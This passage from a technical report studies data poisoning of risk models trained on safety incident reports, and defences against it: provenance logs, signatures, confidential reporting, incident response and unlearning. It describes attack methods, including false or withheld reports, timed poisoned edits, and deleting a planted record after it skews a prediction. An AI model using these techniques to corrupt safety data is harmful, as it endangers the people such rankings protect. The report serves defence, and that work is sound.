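Independent features, such as sales figures, inspection results and medical records, can stop false reports from deciding a score alone, as the vulnerability databases did for the exploit predictor. They can also support a true signal, and outside information of this kind makes it possible to tell 15 true reports from 15 invented ones. But it may arrive late or not record the hazard at all. An inspection that checks a pump's battery won't reveal that nurses keep misreading its display. A model that has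 learned to rely on agreement between its sources may then give the nurses' reports too little weight.

The most promising arrangement is probably to use a robust ranking alongside a separate, sensitive screen. The ranking would set most of the routine order of work. The screen would refer any product with a small cluster of serious or unusual reports to a person, even if the product ranked near the bottom. False reports could still trigger the screen and take some time to read, but they wouldn't directly change the ranking.

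Partition voting could supply both. In the example with 15 true reports, about 13 of the 50 models might rate the new hazard as severe. They would lose the vote, but a rule that sends an item to an analyst whenever at least five models dissent would still flag the hazard. An attacker would have to change nine of the 13 votes to hide it from that rule. Five well-placed false reports could be enough to create a false alarm.

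An attacker could try to flood the screen with false reports. In the worked example, three false reports created a signal for a very small product, so 300 could put about 100 harmless products in front of the analysts and delay their work on a real hazard. It would help to let analysts dismiss clusters quickly, for instance by phoning one or two of the reporters, and to record why they dismissed each one. This would be better than limiting the screen to a fixed number of items, which would turn it into another ranking with a cutoff. The screen also can't show reports that a manufacturer has withheld.

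## Provenance, access control and recovery

Provenance can supply some of the outside information a training method needs to tell true reports of a new hazard from invented ones. It also determines what a safety body can do after an attack, because nobody can remove an attacker's reports from a model without knowing which ones they are.

### What a traceable pipeline records

Take the pilot's report about the faded X again. If the pipeline were fully traceable, the safety body would keep:

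- how it checked who the sender was, if it did, and when the report arrived
- the original text, separate from any edited version
- every later change to the text, codes or label, with the old value, the new value, the time and the person responsible
- every decision to merge the report with another or to exclude it
- which version of the dataset included the report, and which models learned from that version
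- the scores those models produced, and the records behind each score.

The record of a change needs more detail when software proposes the codes, as EASA planned. If an analyst accepts a severity rating that a model proposed, the record should name both the analyst and the model version. The safety body can then find the labels that came from that model if it later turns out to be poisoned.

Scores are easy to overlook because most models can reproduce them later. Alparslan points out that this doesn't hold for a model that reads a table of labelled records when it makes a prediction. An attacker can add a false record, wait for the wrong prediction and then delete the record. The table then looks clean, and nobody can work out where the score came from. The log therefore has to preserve the records the model read, their source and the state of the software that assembled them.

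Linking a model's output to similar reports is useful, but it doesn't establish provenance. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to write hypothetical hazards in the style of ASRS reports. It attaches the most similar real reports to each scenario, but takes them from a set kept back for testing. These reports show that the scenario resembles something that happened, but not which reports led the model to write it. The tool's plausibility score also depends on whether a combination of causes has ever occurred with the outcome, not on how often, so one false report could create a precedent. An analyst could read that report but couldn't find out who had sent it.

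### What hashes, signatures and logs reveal

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Anyone can recalculate it, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code. If someone changes "closed taxiway" to "open taxiway" after the report arrives, its hash will no longer match the one on record. But an attacker who can edit the report may also be able to replace the recorded hash. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a group that sets standards for tracking the origin of digital content, describes the same weakness in software. Some lists of software components include checksums, which serve the same purpose as hashes, but the lists are unsigned, so an attacker can change the checksums.

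A digital signature can show whether a report has changed since it was signed. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the report, and anyone can check that code with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't alter the report and produce a valid new signature. The signature shows which key was used but not who used it, so shared logins and stolen passwords weaken the protection.

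An append-only log is a list that people can add to but not edit. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The log's operator could still rebuild the whole chain, but if the operator regularly gives the latest hash to an outside body, that body would notice if the history changed.

| What someone does | Hash of each report | Signature on each report | Append-only log of all reports and changes |
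|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a report after it arrives | Reveals it, if the stored hash is safe | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Changes a code using their own login | Reveals a change, but not who made it | Shows who signed the new version | Shows the old code, the new code and the order of events |
| Deletes a report | Doesn't reveal it | Doesn't reveal it | Reveals it |
| Adds a report and backdates it | Doesn't reveal it | Doesn't reveal it if the signer is authorised | Shows when it really entered |
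| Submits a false report | Doesn't reveal it | Doesn't reveal it, but shows whose key signed it | Doesn't reveal it |
| Never submits a report | Doesn't reveal it | Doesn't reveal it | Doesn't reveal it |

The last two rows matter most for organisations that report on themselves. Cruise could have signed its report to the road safety regulator, and the signature would have been valid even though the report left out the dragging. Provenance shows who sent a record and whether anyone has changed it since, not whether it is true. Signatures still help after someone discovers a lie, because the sender can't easily deny having sent the report.

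Signatures could make things worse if a safety body treats a verified sender as a reliable one. A model that gives more weight to signed reports from manufacturers than to unsigned ones from patients favours the senders with the strongest motive to make their products look safe.

Detecting withheld reports requires a different measure. An airline's internal system could number each report as staff file it and automatically send the numbers to the regulator. A number without a matching report would show that the airline had withheld one, though not what it contained. The numbering wouldn't help if a supervisor had persuaded an employee not to file at all.

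### Who may write to the data

Alparslan recommends giving people, and the software that collects and assembles the data, only the access they need. A public reporting system can't stop strangers from adding reports, but hardly anyone needs to overwrite one. If coders make corrections by adding a new version, a dishonest coder can still enter a wrong code but can't hide the old one. A safety body could also require a second person to approve the changes most useful to a dishonest insider, such as lowering the severity rating of a death or merging two reports.

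A delay between receiving a report and training on it would help too. NIST describes three real poisoning incidents, all of which relied on the model being continuously updated. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted variants of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal so that its classifier would misjudge the whole family.

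Attackers can exploit predictable updates in a similar way. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can time a false edit to be copied before an editor notices it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. It recommends either copying pages in a random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

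A safety body could keep new reports out of training for, say, three months, while making them available immediately to people and to the sensitive screen described earlier. The delay would give staff time to follow up on suspicious reports. The model would also be slower to learn about new hazards, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

### Confidential reporting

These measures conflict with how some of the best reporting systems work. ASRS removes identities because a pilot who expects punishment may not report a mistake. Once its staff have destroyed the original, they can no longer trace the report or find others by the same person. But even a court order can't make them reveal a name they no longer have, so ASRS can promise reporters more protection than a system that kept names in a locked file could.

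| Channel | What the safety body knows | What it can do about a suspected campaign | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nothing reliable about the sender | Compare the reports with one another and with outside data | One person can pose as many, and staff can't ask questions |
| Confidential, as in ASRS | Who the sender claims to be, until staff remove the details | Contact the sender early on; after that, the same as for an anonymous report | Reporters have to trust the staff |
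| Checked, then replaced by a code | That the sender is, for example, a licensed pilot, and which reports share a sender | Exclude all reports with the same code | A set of linked reports may reveal who the sender is |
| Verified and named | The sender's identity throughout | Question, exclude or prosecute the sender | People may stop reporting their own mistakes |

The third option checks identity before discarding it. The safety body could combine a pilot's licence number with a secret key, calculate a hash of the two and delete the number. The same pilot would always get the same code, so staff could see that one person had filed ten reports without knowing who it was. The key is essential because licence numbers are short, and without it someone could quickly hash every possible number and look for a match. Ideally a separate organisation would hold the key.

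The codes still carry some risk, because five reports from the same small airport could identify a pilot to colleagues even without a name. Changing the key every year would limit how many reports anyone could link, but it would also let an attacker start each year with a clean record.

Blind signing, a cryptographic method that David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, offers more privacy. The licensing authority checks a pilot's identity and signs a few digital tokens without seeing their serial numbers, rather like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The pilot attaches one token to each report. The safety body can confirm that the authority signed the token and that nobody has used it before, but neither organisation can tell whose it is. With a limit of five tokens a year, it would take at least two people to file the six false reports in the worked example. However, the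 safety body couldn't tell which reports came from the same person, so it couldn't remove all the reports from one source. No large safety-reporting system seems to use this method.

Both designs work better for pilots than for patients, because patients have no licence to check. A health record number might work instead, but requiring one would exclude some of the people whose reports a medicines regulator wants.

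Another compromise is to keep identities sealed for a fixed period and then destroy them. The right length is hard to choose. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that attacks commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. If they are right, a six-month period would often end before an attack was noticed. They call for methods that protect patients' privacy while still allowing audits.

ASRS could adopt many of the other provenance measures without weakening its promise. It could sign each record after removing the identifying details and log every later change to the codes. But it should avoid keeping a hash of the original text, because if an employer found a draft of the report on a company computer, a matching hash could confirm that the pilot had sent it.

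### What official guidance and law ask for

Official advice on protecting AI data is easy to find, but little of it is binding and hardly any is about incident reports.

| Document | Status | Does it address incident-report data? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, from the NSA and partners | Advice | Not specifically; it covers data for AI systems in general |
| Taxonomy of attacks, from NIST | Voluntary guidance | Not specifically; it covers machine learning in general |
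| Data safety guidance, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) | Voluntary professional guidance | Partly; it lists data for accident and incident investigations |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk AI systems, but not yet in application | Not specifically |

The NSA wrote its guidance with two other US agencies and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They recommend a signed, append-only database of where data came from, hashes to detect changes, and a signature on each revision by the person who made it. They also advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database. The intended readers include US federal agencies, which include the FDA and NASA, but US co-author CISA only encourages them to review the guidance in its announcement, *New Best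 Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

Some of this advice would be harmful if a safety body followed it literally. The agencies advise using authoritative sources where possible, not storing suspicious data, and removing statistically unusual records before training. These steps suit photographs collected from the web, but, like the automatic filters described earlier, they could discard the first reports of a new hazard.

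The agencies also suggest that gradual changes in a model's data or performance are probably ordinary drift, while abrupt changes probably indicate an attack. The opposite can easily be true of incident data, because honest reports of a new fault often arrive in a burst and a careful attacker can add poisoned reports gradually.

NIST gives shorter advice on targeted poisoning. It suggests access controls, checking and cleaning the data, and proof of the data's origin and integrity. It presents these as ways to reduce only some of the risk.

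The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for people who work on systems whose failure could hurt someone, has the guidance closest to this subject. It divides safety-related data into 25 main categories, including data for training machine-learning systems and data that supports accident or incident investigations. An incident report used to train a risk model belongs to both. The guidance also lists properties that data may need, such as traceability to a source and an audit trail of changes. For each property, it offers prompts such as "loss", "incorrect", "multiple" and "too late" to help people think of what could go wrong. For incident reports, these correspond naturally to withheld, false, duplicate and delayed reports. Another listed property, the ability to delete data permanently, conflicts with traceability when reports are confidential.

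Only the AI Act creates a legal duty. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their output by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning. The article also requires developers to address feedback loops, in which a system's output influences its later input. This would be relevant to a model that retrains on ratings it proposed.

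The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act so that the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

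Even then, many risk models will probably fall outside the duty. A regulator's tool for ranking incident reports is not obviously one of the listed uses, and it is not a component of a product. For aviation, which is treated separately, the amendment requires the people who write detailed EU rules to take the AI Act's requirements into account for AI safety components, but a tool that codes reports at EASA's offices is probably not one.

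The words "unauthorised third parties" also fit incident reporting poorly. An airline that files a false report is an authorised contributor using the proper channel. The passage on data poisoning doesn't repeat those words, so it may cover such an airline, but a court or regulator would have to decide. (Alparslan raises a related question about models that read a table at the moment of prediction, since the table is neither clearly training data nor clearly input data under the Act.)

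### What to do about suspected tampering

None of these documents gives a full procedure for handling a poisoned risk ranking. The procedure below combines their advice with the methods from earlier sections.

1. Freeze the ranking and save the current data, model and logs.
2. Compare the ranking with the last trusted version.
3. Remove records by source and retrain.
4. Test which conclusions survive.
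5. Notify everyone who relied on the ranking.

**Freezing** stops updates to the model while the reporting system stays open. Analysts can work from the last trusted ranking, but somebody has to read new serious reports directly because the frozen ranking won't reflect them. Attackers might stage an easily detected attack to cause a freeze, so the safety body should be able to work this way for several weeks.

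A comparison of model versions should start with the items that crossed the cutoff for investigation, especially those that dropped below it. Scoring today's reports with both the old and new models helps to locate the cause. If an infusion pump ranks low only with the new model, the likely cause is the training data; if it ranks low with both, the cause is probably in the reports being scored. The last version before the alarm may not be trustworthy either, so staff may have to go back through several versions to find when the pump's rank changed. Because attacks may go unnoticed for a long time, the safety body should keep more than a year of old versions.

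To remove records by source, an analyst leaves out one sender, coder or data feed at a time and checks what changes. This works well when the false reports share a source. In the worked example, a manufacturer hid product B's signal by withholding four reports and adding 60 harmless ones. Leaving out those 60 raises the proportional reporting ratio from just under 2 to 2.24, so the signal returns even though the four withheld reports are still missing.

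According to NIST, poison forensics takes a wrong prediction found after a learned model is deployed and traces it back to the malicious training records. Like tRONI, it needs a known error to start from.

Testing a conclusion by removing reports is difficult because a signal can also disappear when the safety body removes honest ones. Product A had a ratio of 2.17 after the attack, with 11 reports of event E out of 506. Removing all six false reports lowers the ratio to 1.0, but removing a single genuine report of E lowers it to 1.98, which also ends the signal. A conclusion that fails this test needs further checks, such as a search of medical records, but the failure doesn't show that the source was dishonest. Excluded reports should stay in the archive with the reason for their exclusion, so that staff can restore any that turn out to be true.

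Staff should also check past decisions. If a pump fell below the cutoff in March and the safety body discovers the attack in November, correcting the ranking will still leave the accidents in between uninvestigated.

**Notifying** users requires knowing who they are. NASA asked people who run automated scripts on ASRS data to identify themselves because of a format change, but a list of those users would also be useful after an attack. The notice should identify the affected versions and items, since a hospital or another regulator cannot act on a warning that "some data may be unreliable". Anyone who trained a model on the public data would also need to retrain it.

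### Whether unlearning undoes poisoning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Many risk models don't need it. An analyst can recalculate a disproportionality score in seconds after deleting a report, and training a model like Siow's on 475 events takes very little computing. A model that reads a table when it makes a prediction doesn't need retraining at all. Deleting a false record from the table keeps it out of later predictions, although earlier wrong predictions still need correcting.

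Partition voting also reduces the retraining needed to remove false reports. Six false reports affect at most six of the 50 models, so the developer can delete the reports and retrain only those models. The result is the same as if the false reports had never been included, provided the groups share no features calculated from the whole database.

Unlearning is more attractive for large neural networks, including language models, because retraining them can be very expensive. The usual methods are approximate. They adjust the finished model, for example by training it a little further on the records being kept, in the hope that it will end up close to a retrained one.

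Evidence suggests that approximate unlearning does not reliably undo poisoning. In 2024, Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned image classifiers and language models, then applied several approximate unlearning methods to the poisoned records. The methods failed to remove the effects across several types of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget, and the researchers concluded that the methods offered limited benefit over retraining. The test was favourable to unlearning because the researchers knew exactly which records were poisoned.

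Safety bodies would usually know only some of the false reports. Shashwat Goel and colleagues studied that problem in the same year, also with image classifiers. Most methods worked only if the defender had identified most of the bad records, and the same was true of full retraining without the known ones. One method had limited success when the defender had identified only a small portion. Neither team tested a risk model trained on incident reports, but the second team's result probably carries over in part, since any false reports left in the data will keep influencing a retrained model.

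Adding clean data does not replace removing poisoned data. The NSA and its partners suggest outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones so that the model "forgets" them, but they note that this works only during training and only when there are few poisoned examples. There may also be no more clean data to add for a product with four genuine reports.

Retraining from a trusted copy of the data is therefore the safest option where a safety body has the resources. But deleting the false reports may not be enough. If analysts accepted the poisoned model's severity ratings, those ratings are now labels on genuine reports, and a new model will learn from them. The safety body has to find every label the poisoned model proposed and have someone rate those reports again. It can do that only if it recorded where each label came from.
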